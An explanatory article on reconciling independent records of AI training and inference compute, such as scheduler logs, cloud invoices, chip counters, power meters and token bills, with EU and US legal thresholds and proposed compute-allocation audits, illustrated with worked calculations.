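# Cross-checking independent records of AI compute and usage: what discrepancies reveal and what shared faults hide

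## Who reports AI compute and usage, and who else keeps a record

AI developers record how much computing power, or *compute*, they use and what they use it for. Several laws now impose duties based on the total computation used to train a model, a figure that usually comes from the developer's own logs. Other parties also hold records of this activity. Cloud companies meter the chips they rent out so they can bill for them, electricity utilities meter the power entering a site, and businesses that buy access to a model receive invoices. Cross-checking means converting two such records to the same unit and comparing them, much as an accountant checks a ledger against a bank statement. For AI compute, the schemes closest to this are still proposals.

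### What the totals count

A developer *trains* a model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through it and gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. Developers often follow this with *fine-tuning*, which is further training on smaller or more specialised data, and *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks and software reinforces whatever scored well. *Inference* is the use of the model, such as computing a reply to a customer's question. Language models take in and produce *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and developers usually charge business customers by the token.

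Laws measure training compute in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, and one FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of such numbers. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines the term slightly more broadly as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations per second.

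Engineers and accountants mostly work in *GPU-hours*. A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is one such chip for one hour. The term can refer to the time chips are allocated or the time they run. Someone who books eight chips for ten hours and leaves half of them idle has used 80 GPU-hours by allocation and 40 by running time, so a figure means little unless readers know which measure it uses.

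To get from hours to FLOP, one multiplies:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days at 34% utilization, or about 130 million allocated GPU-hours. If the same chips had run for 90 days at 17%, the rental bill would have been the same, but they would have completed half as many operations.

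Regulators ask for these totals largely because compute is easier to measure than danger. Heim and colleagues argue that new abilities, and the risks they bring, are likely to appear first in models that took a great deal of compute to train. Once a model is in service, its compute use rises with the number of copies running and their speed. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, adds that measuring compute is technically feasible for inspectors and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. Auditors also want a breakdown of the total by use, so that they can check claims such as a company's statement that it has moved its chips from research to serving customers. However, Heim and colleagues warn that self-reporting may not always be reliable, because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results.

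### What the law requires, and who checks

In the European Union, Article 51 of the AI Act sets out when a general-purpose model counts as one with "systemic risk" (European Commission, *Article 51*, text consolidated to 27 July 2026). Under its second paragraph, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (reproduced from the official journal by the German data-protection firm DATUREX). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers can often know early because large training runs take considerable planning, as Pinsent Masons note from the Act's recitals. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines, republished by PPC Land (2025), give methods for estimating training compute.

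The Commission may demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but neither it nor anyone else has a standing duty to check the FLOP figure against other evidence. When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These criteria, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* page, allow training compute to be given in FLOP or through a combination of other variables, such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of the training. Records of all three exist outside the training logs.

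California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, shows that the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Before or when it deploys a new model, a developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and publish a safety framework. The required contents do not include a compute total. The developer therefore uses its own count to decide whether the law applies, and no outside party has to repeat that count.

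SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who meets them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect the same day and uses the same 10^26 threshold. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty requires developers to report a compute total, so neither provides for anyone to check one.

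*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that California had passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The article also gives an example of how closely tied checkers and developers can be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used $400,000 worth of tokens to investigate a hack of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and OpenAI paid for the credits.

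### The records of a training run and of a month's use

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for thirty days, or 7.2 million allocated GPU-hours, and trains one model on them. A *job scheduler*, the program that queues work and assigns chips to it, logs how many chips each user got and for how long. The training program logs steps, tokens and speed. The cloud provider meters the rental and sends an invoice. Counters in the chips tally instructions and memory traffic, meters measure electricity at the racks and at the site boundary, and network equipment logs the data that passes between machines. When the developer later sells access to the model, a month of customer use produces most of the same records, but with bills for tokens instead of a training log.

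Some of these records are less precise than their names suggest. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page, a public dashboard for one of its computing clusters, reports 810,100 GPU-hours "delivered" in the year to date and values them at $2.7 million in avoided cloud costs. The dollar figure is based on allocated GPU-hours, so it includes time when a chip was reserved but idle. The cluster's scheduler, a widely used program called Slurm, records that a job used a GPU but not which model, so the page labels the dollar figure an estimate. Converting the hours into FLOP would also require knowing the model, because the formula uses each chip's peak speed.

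Chip counters measure computation more directly, although reading them may require the chip vendor's own tool. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that an overseer can rely on little of the telemetry on current GPUs. Electricity use is harder to hide but also harder to interpret. Heim and colleagues observe that a machine draws far more power under load than at rest, but that power does not rise in proportion to computing performance, so a meter reading needs calibration for the particular device.

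Network records are good evidence of which machines worked together, because chips that share a training run exchange data in large, regular patterns. These records are cheapest to collect at the boundary of the site. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, nacicankaya (2026) estimates that the upfront cost of tapping traffic between a data center and the outside world is under 0.01% of the cost of the data center. The training patterns are in the traffic inside the building, which is much heavier, and taps there would probably have to be introduced in phases.

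| Record | Who makes it | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler log | Whoever operates the cluster, either the developer or a cloud provider | GPU-hours allocated to each job, with user, start and end | Whether the chips were busy; the purpose of the job; sometimes the chip model |
| Training log | The developer's training program | Steps, tokens processed, speed, often utilization | Other jobs, including trial runs and abandoned runs that have logs of their own |
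| Cloud metering and invoice | The cloud provider | Chips reserved or used, multiplied by time; data in and out; price | The purpose of the work; chips that the developer owns or rents elsewhere |
| Chip counters | The chip, through the vendor's software | Instructions, memory traffic, activity over time | The customer or project behind the work; chips that nobody reads out |
| Rack electricity meter | The data-center operator | Power and energy drawn by a group of machines | The kind of calculation; the split between jobs on the same rack |
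| Utility electricity meter | The electricity company | Energy delivered to the whole site | The split between chips, cooling and tenants; power generated on site |
| Network log | The data-center operator or cloud provider | Volume, time, source and destination of traffic | The content of encrypted traffic; calculations inside a single machine |
| Token bill | The company that sells access to the model | Tokens in and out for each paying account; price | Free use and the seller's internal use; the compute spent on each token |

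Who makes a record depends a good deal on whether the developer owns its data centers. When a developer rents its chips, the company it rents from also has the invoices. A developer that runs its own data centers makes nearly every record in the table itself, apart from the utility's reading. Each customer has a copy of its token bill, but that copy shows only what the seller charged. A customer has a second count only if it tallied its own tokens, and one customer's tally covers a small fraction of the month's total.

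### Cloud providers as record keepers

A 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues gives the fullest early account of how governments could use cloud companies' records to oversee AI developers. It compares cloud providers with banks, which governments already require to identify customers, keep records and stop illicit payments. Providers could take on four roles: securing infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Record keeping is the least demanding because it requires no new analysis. Providers already collect the data to bill customers, maintain their machines and detect fraud. Governments could use this data to follow trends in AI development, link heavy use to a real legal entity and reconstruct events after an incident.

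The paper sorts the data into layers by depth. The top layer is billing records, which show the hardware a customer requested and the hours of use, and which customers would find very hard or impossible to falsify. The next layer is power draw and network load for a whole cluster, which providers also already collect. Below that is the activity of individual chips, which only some providers collect. The bottom layer is code, training data and model settings, which providers by design cannot normally see. A provider can use the upper layers to calculate what the paper calls a compute budget. The theoretical budget uses the peak speed of the rented chips, the time the customer had them and an assumed utilization. The empirical budget replaces the assumed utilization with measurements from the hardware.

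Both budgets give only an upper limit for any one piece of work, because a customer with enough chips for one very large model may have trained five small ones instead. The paper proposes that the developer tell the provider how it divided the compute, and that the provider check whether the observed use fits. This is a full cross-check because there are two accounts of the same activity and one party is responsible for comparing them.

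A developer could still split a model's training between two providers so that neither bill reaches the legal threshold. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to estimate the rate of use as well as the total, because a reportable run shows up in the rate first. Two other weaknesses are harder to fix. No major provider publishes its exact procedure for measuring and invoicing use, so outsiders have to take the quality of the metering on trust. Also, much of the most advanced work happens at companies that own their cloud or have an exclusive partner. Heim and colleagues sensibly want in-house providers to come under the same rules, but an in-house invoice is much weaker evidence than one from an unrelated company.

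The case study is based on Executive Order 14110, under which US providers were to report foreign customers who trained very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A newer proposal, for audits inside AI developers, comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and wants companies to "pace" it by delaying the arrival of more capable systems. In August 2026, the group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research, with outside auditors inside the companies to check them. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed such checks without tying them to any particular rule about shares. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute, and third-party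 auditors would verify the reports.

Lifland asks the auditor to confirm that the compute open to inspection is allocated as the company claims, and that the company has no other, hidden compute. A company could cheat by mislabelling work that the auditor can inspect or by doing the forbidden work on hidden compute.

A week later Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the mechanics. Each company would build a database that accounts for all its compute in GPU-hours. Every entry would carry the type of GPU and the time window, and the remaining fields would depend on the kind of work:

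- For research and development, the log names the owner of the job, the code and the datasets. It also points to the jobs and AI agents that the work started, and to the agent that started it, if there was one.
- For external inference, meaning service to customers, it holds the customer's access key or login, the model, the number of tokens and a note of whether the output feeds into training. It keeps the transcript too, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to retain data.
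- Internal inference has the same fields, with a pointer to any research jobs it launched.
- Monitoring, in which one model screens the use of another, has an owner, a model, tokens and a pointer to the work under watch.

The company then converts its different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. Partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand, it sorts the work into "capabilities", meaning anything that helps make models more powerful, and "non-capabilities". It also estimates idle compute from spare machines, downtime and racks not yet in use. In the paper's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 4% to safeguards and 4% to other research, while 7% sits idle. The remaining 2% also serves customers, but the company trains on the results, so it counts towards capabilities and brings that share to 66%.

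Dean and Larsen suggest a public disclosure every two weeks. It would report the shares, the method, the chip-conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random with probability proportional to their compute. They would start by placing the disclosure in the framework that SB 53 already requires. This would give it some legal force, because the statute forbids large developers to make materially false statements about their compliance with their own frameworks.

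A third-party auditor would verify each disclosure, but Dean and Larsen concede that their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even then. That figure is a forecast that should have wide error margins, because no company has yet tested the scheme under such pressure. If the 6% is a share of all compute, it is larger than the whole 4% that the example assigns to non-capabilities research. In the version posted on the group's blog the next day, Larsen and Dean (2026) say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

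### Two records of one month

The database at the centre of this scheme is a single record made by the company under audit. An auditor can catch mislabelled jobs by reading it carefully, but to find work that was never entered, the auditor needs a source outside the database, such as a chip inventory, an invoice or a meter.

The database of the developer with 10,000 rented chips shows 7.2 million allocated GPU-hours for the month, while the cloud provider's invoice shows 7.68 million. The missing 480,000 GPU-hours may be an undeclared training run. They may equally come from extra machines that the developer reserved and never used, or from a billing period that began two days before the month did, since 10,000 chips add 240,000 GPU-hours a day. In any case, the difference needs explaining, and it can only be found by comparing the two records.

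Suppose the provider draws up its invoice from the same scheduler log that fills the developer's database. A rack missing from that log will be missing from both documents, even though they agree to the hour. Their agreement therefore doesn't confirm that either is complete. To detect the missing rack, an auditor would need a record that doesn't rely on that log.

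## Putting two records into the same unit, period and scope

Two accurate records of the same computing work will usually show different totals because people keep them for different purposes. A cloud company counts the usage it can charge for, while a research team counts the runs it wants to learn from and may ignore what the chips did between them. So before interpreting a difference, an auditor chooses one quantity for both records, decides whose work belongs in it, fixes the dates and converts the units. The auditor then lists whatever one record includes and the other leaves out, and counts only the remaining difference as a discrepancy.

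Suppose the developer with 10,000 rented chips, all Nvidia H100s, keeps them for 90 days and trains one large model. The cloud provider bills for 21.6 million GPU-hours (10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours). The developer's own log adds up to 20.9 million, which is 700,000 GPU-hours, or 3.2%, less than the bill. The developer also reports that the model has 400 billion *parameters* (weights) and processed 12.8 trillion tokens in training.

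### Choosing the quantity, the boundary and the dates

GPU-hours are the obvious unit for comparing a bill with a log. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call chip-hours a fairly coarse measure but note that the industry already bills by them. Adding up job durations overstates GPU-hours when jobs run on the same chip at the same time. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) lists ten training runs whose durations total 105 hours, but the runs overlapped and all took place within 11.2 hours. If they shared a single GPU throughout, as the paper assumes, they used 11.2 GPU-hours, and the summed durations are more than nine times the actual chip time.

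The boundary determines which jobs, accounts, sites and subsidiaries count. Published figures often cover only the runs that produced the reported results. The experiments in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training* (2026) used about 1,069 GPU-hours, but the whole project used about 1,725 because it also included preliminary sweeps, tuning and reruns of failed jobs. An invoice for the whole project would therefore show about 61% more GPU-hours than the published experiments, even if both records were accurate.

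An invoice covers whatever the contract covers, which may also include a subsidiary whose jobs never pass through the developer's scheduler. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) defines a developer broadly enough to include several legal entities in formal partnership, so that splitting a project between companies doesn't reduce its total. For a cross-check, the two sides need a written list of the accounts and sites in scope, and each has to limit its record to that list.

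A more ordinary problem is that two figures may cover different periods. The University of Chicago dashboard shows 810,100 GPU-hours and, nearby, 246 GPU-years, which is about 2.15 million GPU-hours at 8,760 hours per year. Both can be right, because the first covers the year to date and the second covers all recorded history.

Multiplying a project's largest number of chips by its length is also a mistake. Soofi S, a language model for German and English, ran on "up to 512" chips from 24 March to 13 May 2026. Using all 512 chips for those 50 days would come to about 614,000 GPU-hours, but *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives the actual use as roughly 253,000, or 41% of that.

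### Two ways to estimate training FLOP

Laws set their compute thresholds in FLOP, so records in other units have to be converted. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two ways to do this, one based on the hardware and one on the model's architecture.

The hardware formula is the familiar product of chips, seconds, peak speed and utilization, written C = N × L × H × U in PPC Land's copy of the annex. The Commission takes 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations per second, as the peak of an H100. With 40% utilization, the example gives:

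10,000 × 7,776,000 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each stretch separately and adds the results. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thomson* for a model from the information company Thomson Reuters. They split the work into seven blocks that each used between 32 and 224 chips, and calculated totals of 87,842 GPU-hours and 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

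Their total depends heavily on U. They estimated utilization separately for each stage from measurements on a smaller model, which makes the total about 2.2 times what a uniform 30% would give. For the longest stage they used 85%, which looks high. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, and Baker and colleagues say that training commonly achieves around 50%. The 85% may be the share of time the chips were busy, which many monitoring tools also call GPU utilization. The wording of the Commission's annex, "average percentage of GPU utilisation", does little to rule out that reading. Using 43% instead would halve the estimate for that stage and reduce the model's total by about a quarter.

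The architecture formula needs no information about chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token (the *forward pass*), each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards (the *backward pass*) takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter. In the example, 6 × 400 billion × 12.8 trillion is again about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

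The 6 is an approximation. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives the usual range as 5 to 8, which would spread the example from 2.6 to 4.1 × 10^25. Recomputation can raise the figure. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again later. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, making eight. The Commission lets developers leave recomputation out, but the chips still perform it, so a counter in the chips could register 4.1 × 10^25 operations for a run that the developer correctly reports as 3.1 × 10^25. Baker and colleagues call the count with recomputation "hardware FLOP" and the count without it "model FLOP", and anyone comparing a chip counter with a legal total has to make the same distinction.

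The formula also assumes a *dense* model, in which every parameter works on every token. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In *EngGPT2*, Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) describe an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. They estimate 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP from the hardware. The architecture formula gives 4.5 × 10^22 with 3 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, but 2.4 × 10^23 with all 16 billion parameters, more than four times the hardware estimate. Using the paper's more exact active share of 20.27%, or about 3.2 billion parameters, raises the lower architecture figure to 4.9 × 10^22.

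Developers may use either formula or another method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission expects them to document their assumptions. In the example, the true value could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The margin on either side is about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as large as the EU's threshold. This tolerance is reasonable for an estimate that a developer may have to make before training ends, but it would be much too loose for GPU-hours, which both sides can count.

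### What the two formulas share

On paper the formulas have no input in common. The overlap comes in through utilization. A developer normally finds it by taking the tokens that the cluster processes per second, multiplying by 6 × P to get operations per second, and dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips:

U = 6 × P × (D ÷ L) ÷ (N × H)

When this U is substituted into the hardware formula, the chips, the seconds and the peak speed cancel. That leaves 6 × P × D, so the two estimates agree by algebra. In the example, 12.8 trillion tokens in 90 days is about 165 tokens per second per chip, or 40% of peak. If the developer had overstated its tokens by 10%, both estimates would rise by 10% and still agree.

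To test the token count, the auditor needs a utilization figure from another source, such as chip counters or similar runs by other developers. With the 38–43% range from Llama 3.1, the hardware formula gives 2.9 to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. This check is rough, but it doesn't depend on the developer's token count.

The hours and the utilization must also describe the same stretch of time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, contains enough detail to try both formulas on a real run. The initial training of the 32-billion-parameter model covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 9.5 days on 512 H100s, then 35 days on 1,024, for a total of about 977,000 GPU-hours. At the reported utilization of 41%, the hardware formula gives 1.43 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 35% higher than the 1.06 × 10^24 from the architecture formula.

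Most of this gap comes from lost time. At the report's training speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip, 5.5 trillion tokens need only about 780,000 GPU-hours. The stated durations include crashes, restarts and other engineering problems, so about a fifth of the chip time did not go into training at full speed. The 41% applies only to the remaining time. A smaller gap remains because 1,960 tokens per second is 38% of peak, counting six operations per parameter. The researchers probably counted some work that this simple formula omits.

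The developer in the running example could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Its 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP is 40% of peak over the billed hours and 41.3% over the logged hours. Applying the 41.3% to the billed hours would overstate the total by 3%.

An auditor can also run the conversion backwards. Baker and colleagues propose dividing the operations a developer declares by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilization, to see how many chip-hours the declared work explains. They want the assumed utilization to be on the high side, so that a developer cannot hide work by running more efficiently than expected. But this may make an honest developer look as if it is hiding work. If the auditor assumes 50%, the declared training explains only 17.3 million of the 21.6 million billed GPU-hours, leaving 4.3 million unexplained. To limit such false alarms, Baker and colleagues suggest estimating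 what utilization is achievable in practice instead of using a large overestimate.

### Where 700,000 GPU-hours can go

The gap between the bill and the log needs no conversion into FLOP, and it could have several innocent causes. The provider charges for all the time the developer has the chips reserved, but the training log may count only the time when the model was learning. If the entire cluster sat idle for 70 hours in 90 days, or about 47 minutes a day, that alone would account for the difference. The Olmo 3 team lost a much larger share of its time during reinforcement learning, which took about five days, including at least one lost to instability.

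Failed jobs can drop out of a log. In *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), a biology project, 309 training attempts used 17,506 accelerator-hours (hours multiplied by the number of chips). Crashed and failed runs made up 10% of the total, and runs still going when the researchers took their snapshot made up another 4%. Adding up only the runs marked "finished" would miss both groups. That label meant only that the logging program had closed properly, so a "finished" run might not have reached its goal.

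Large clusters may also keep spare machines ready to replace broken ones. In the example, 324 idle spares would be enough to explain the gap.

Billing increments matter much less here. If the provider rounds each rental up to a full hour, an unbroken 90-day rental gains at most one hour per chip, or 10,000 GPU-hours in all. The same rule would multiply the bill for a ten-minute job by six, so rounding matters more when a developer rents chips for many short jobs.

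Time zone differences mostly shift hours from one month to another. Suppose the provider ends each month at midnight in London and the developer at midnight in California, eight hours later. If the rental begins at the start of the provider's month, its first eight hours fall into the developer's previous month. With 10,000 chips, that moves 80,000 GPU-hours, about 1.1% of a 30-day bill. The effect disappears once both records cover the whole rental.

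Late entries have a similar effect. Some systems record a job's hours only when the job ends. If a job has been running on 2,000 GPUs for five days at the cut-off, its 240,000 GPU-hours are missing from the log. Repeating the comparison a few weeks later should remove this part of the gap.

Mixed chip types can instead hide a difference, because two records may agree on GPU-hours but differ in computation. Suppose a tenth of the 21.6 million GPU-hours ran on A100s, older Nvidia chips with a peak of 312 teraFLOP/s each. At the same utilization, total computation would fall by about 7%, from 3.1 × 10^25 to 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with no change in GPU-hours.

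The University of Chicago cluster's scheduler doesn't log the GPU model. To price the hours, the university assumes that people used each model in proportion to the number installed, which it admits is "certainly not exactly true". The newest cards are in greatest demand, so the estimate is probably too low. The mix also changes over time, from mostly A40s in 2023 to mostly H200s in 2026. An auditor converting the cluster's hours into FLOP would have to make a similar assumption and would need to know when the university installed each batch of chips.

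Idle time, spares, lost jobs and late entries all make the bill larger than the log, so they can't explain a log that is larger than the bill. In that case, the developer may have counted shared chips twice or used machines from outside the contract.

A gap between two records can have many innocent explanations. The 3.2% gap in this example is 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilization, which is roughly enough for the initial training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. To account for a gap that large, the developer has to quantify each cause from a source such as a maintenance log or an inventory of spares and subtract it, not just list possible causes.

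### Accounting rules that change the total

Two people can agree on every hour the chips ran and still disagree about how much of that time counts as "training". For general-purpose models below the systemic-risk level, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. To decide whether a model reaches that level, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that adds to the model's capabilities. Each record has to be labelled to show which of these two amounts it contains.

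Casper and colleagues instead want developers to count all the compute they use on a project, with a few exemptions, because any narrower rule gives companies a reason to move work into whatever category is exempt. For example, DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, but Casper and colleagues point out that this figure leaves out the stronger model that helped to teach DeepSeek-V3.

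| Activity | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned training runs | Leave out if the only benefit was what people learned | Count |
| Private synthetic data | Count, including discarded samples | Count |
| Training a "teacher" model whose outputs train the new one | Leave out | Count |
| Someone else's open model as a starting point | Count the compute behind its weights | Leave out |
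| Tests of the finished model | Leave out if purely diagnostic | Count, unless they serve only to reduce risks to society |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Count |

These choices can create differences many times larger than the 3.2% gap. Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. Suppose the developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best 1 trillion. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, so the whole batch takes about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rule all of it counts, because the developer had to produce the rejected samples to find the good ones. This raises the model's total from 3.1 × 10^25 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that counted only the tokens it kept would add a tenth as much.

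Abandoned runs affect the bill and the legal total differently. If the developer had spent 15 days on a failed first attempt before the 90 days began, the provider would have billed another 3.6 million GPU-hours. Casper and colleagues would count those hours, but under the Commission's guidelines the developer could probably leave them out if it reused nothing from the attempt except the lessons. The bill would then exceed the hours behind the reported total by a sixth, even if both records were perfect.

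Thomson began as the open model Qwen3.5-397B, so its compute total depends on whether that model's training is counted. The 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP that Chen and colleagues report covers only the stages they ran themselves. Casper and colleagues would accept this, since outsiders often can't find out how much compute an open model took to train. In its annex, the Commission tells developers to include the compute behind pre-existing weights, although the guidelines have separate provisions for companies that modify someone else's model. The figure can be compared with Thomson's own GPU bill, but comparing it with the total for a model trained from scratch would be misleading.

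Casper and colleagues concede that no set of rules removes every ambiguity, so they want developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check, with a reason for each estimate and exemption. For cross-checking, this itemisation may be more useful than the rules. If a failed attempt and synthetic data each have their own line, the auditor can add or remove them until the report covers the same work as the invoice.

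### Comparing tokens logged with tokens billed

The law offers less guidance on usage than on training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models in use, finds that every existing compute-threshold regime attaches its duties to training rather than inference. A developer and an auditor comparing usage records must therefore write their own definitions.

Suppose the developer also sells its model through a reseller, a cloud company that offers the model on its own platform and bills customers itself. In one month the developer logs 1,000 billion tokens through the reseller, excluding direct sales, and the reseller bills for 940 billion. The reseller shows that 28 billion tokens went to free trials, 17 billion to interrupted replies it didn't charge for, and 9 billion to its own tests. That leaves 6 billion unexplained, or 0.6% of the developer's count.

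The comparison only works if both companies count tokens the same way. Many models write out hidden reasoning before they answer, and one record may include it while the other counts only the visible reply. Sellers often charge a reduced rate for *cached* input, which is text the model has recently processed and need not process again in full. A log of fresh computation might omit those tokens, but the bill would include them. Different models may also split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, so the companies should compare each model separately.

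A bill that gives only a sum of money is harder to use. If input costs $1 per million tokens and output costs $5, a $10 charge could mean 10 million input tokens, 2 million output tokens or a mix of the two. The auditor needs to know the split between input and output, as well as any discounts.

Token counts are also a poor guide to GPU-hours. At two operations per parameter per token, the 940 billion billed tokens require about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP on the 400-billion-parameter model. On H100s this would take about 530,000 GPU-hours at 40% utilization and 2.1 million at 10%. Baker and colleagues say utilization can range from below 1% to around 90% across all kinds of work. A token bill is therefore a fairly close check on a token log, but it gives little information about how many chips were needed to serve the customers.

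## How far each kind of record can be wrong

Once two records cover the same work in the same unit, some of the remaining difference may be measurement error. A scheduler log can be accurate to within a small fraction of a percent, while an estimate of FLOP from electricity use is often off by 10% or more.

Random error makes some readings too high and others too low, so averaging reduces it. If n readings have independent errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is smaller than that of a single reading by a factor of √n. A hundred such readings that are each about 5% off give an average that is about 0.5% off. Averaging does not reduce a constant bias, so if a meter always reads 5% high, the average of a year's readings will also be 5% high.

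The same fault can be random or constant, depending on what the auditor averages over. Suppose the power sensor on one chip always reads 4% high. Averaging more readings from that chip won't remove the error. But if the next sensor reads 3% low and the others are also scattered high and low, the errors largely cancel in a total for 10,000 chips. If the manufacturer set every sensor slightly high, that shared error stays in the total.

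### Logs, invoices and counters

A scheduler's count of allocated GPU-hours should be the most exact of these records. Slurm logs each job's start and end to the second, so rounding changes the length of a one-hour job by at most about 0.03%. Badly set clocks add little error. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green 500*, measured the power of an H100 cluster at a Swiss university with meters that had no access to network time, and the meters ended up about two seconds apart. An error of that size in a scheduler's clock would be 0.06% of an hour. However, these figures apply only to jobs in the log.

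Rounding cloud usage up to the next hour adds at most 0.05% to the metered time of an unbroken 90-day rental. Outsiders can't quantify the accuracy of the meter itself while its procedures remain unpublished.

A developer's training log can be much further off, because its utilization figure depends on a formula that someone has to keep up to date. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on 288 chips at Nvidia. The job's log gave a utilization of 54.27%, but counters in the chips showed 25.58%. The software's formula didn't fit the model's architecture and counted far too many operations. Only about 20% of the workloads the paper reviewed reported utilization at all.

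One counter gives the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix-multiplication units are busy. Multiplying that share by the chip's current clock speed, as a fraction of its maximum, gives an estimate of utilization. In controlled tests on the H100 and the newer GB200, this estimate was within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding. At 40% utilization, two points is a relative error of 5%.

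This instrument has both kinds of error. The clock reading is a momentary sample, so its error averages out over many readings. The chip also processes matrices in fixed-size blocks and pads any incomplete block with zeros, which adds unnecessary operations. For large matrices, this typically raises the count by 2–5%, and by up to 12% for awkward sizes. Padding never lowers the count, so taking more readings doesn't remove this error.

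Across 608 real training jobs, the correlation between the counters and the developers' own figures was 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Part of the mismatch came from mistakes in the developers' formulas, two of which were found through the comparison. Pedersen and colleagues, who found those two, work for Nvidia, which makes the chips and the software that reads the counters.

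### Power sensors on the chips

Most modern Nvidia chips have a built-in power sensor, which users can read with the free tool nvidia-smi. In the best-known test of these readings, *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) examined more than 70 Nvidia cards, up to the H100, and compared about 20 of them with an external meter. Under a steady load, most readings were within 5% of the meter's. Nvidia had documented an accuracy of within 5 watts, but a 5% error on a chip drawing 700 watts is 35 watts.

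Each card's power reading was off by a constant percentage, with no clear pattern by model or manufacturer. If the errors are independent, a 5% error per card averages out to about 0.05% for a cluster of 10,000 cards. Yang and colleagues caution that the errors won't necessarily cancel in this way.

They also found that the A100 measures its power for only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, although its default reading is an average over one second. Under a steady load the gap hardly matters, because power draw is about the same during the unmeasured 75% of the time. But when they switched an A100 between high and low power every tenth of a second or so, repeated energy measurements varied by as much as 30%. Adding short delays, so that the samples fell on different parts of the cycle, cut the variation to below 5%. Over a long training run the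 samples should also fall on different parts of the cycle, unless the training steps are in sync with the sensor.

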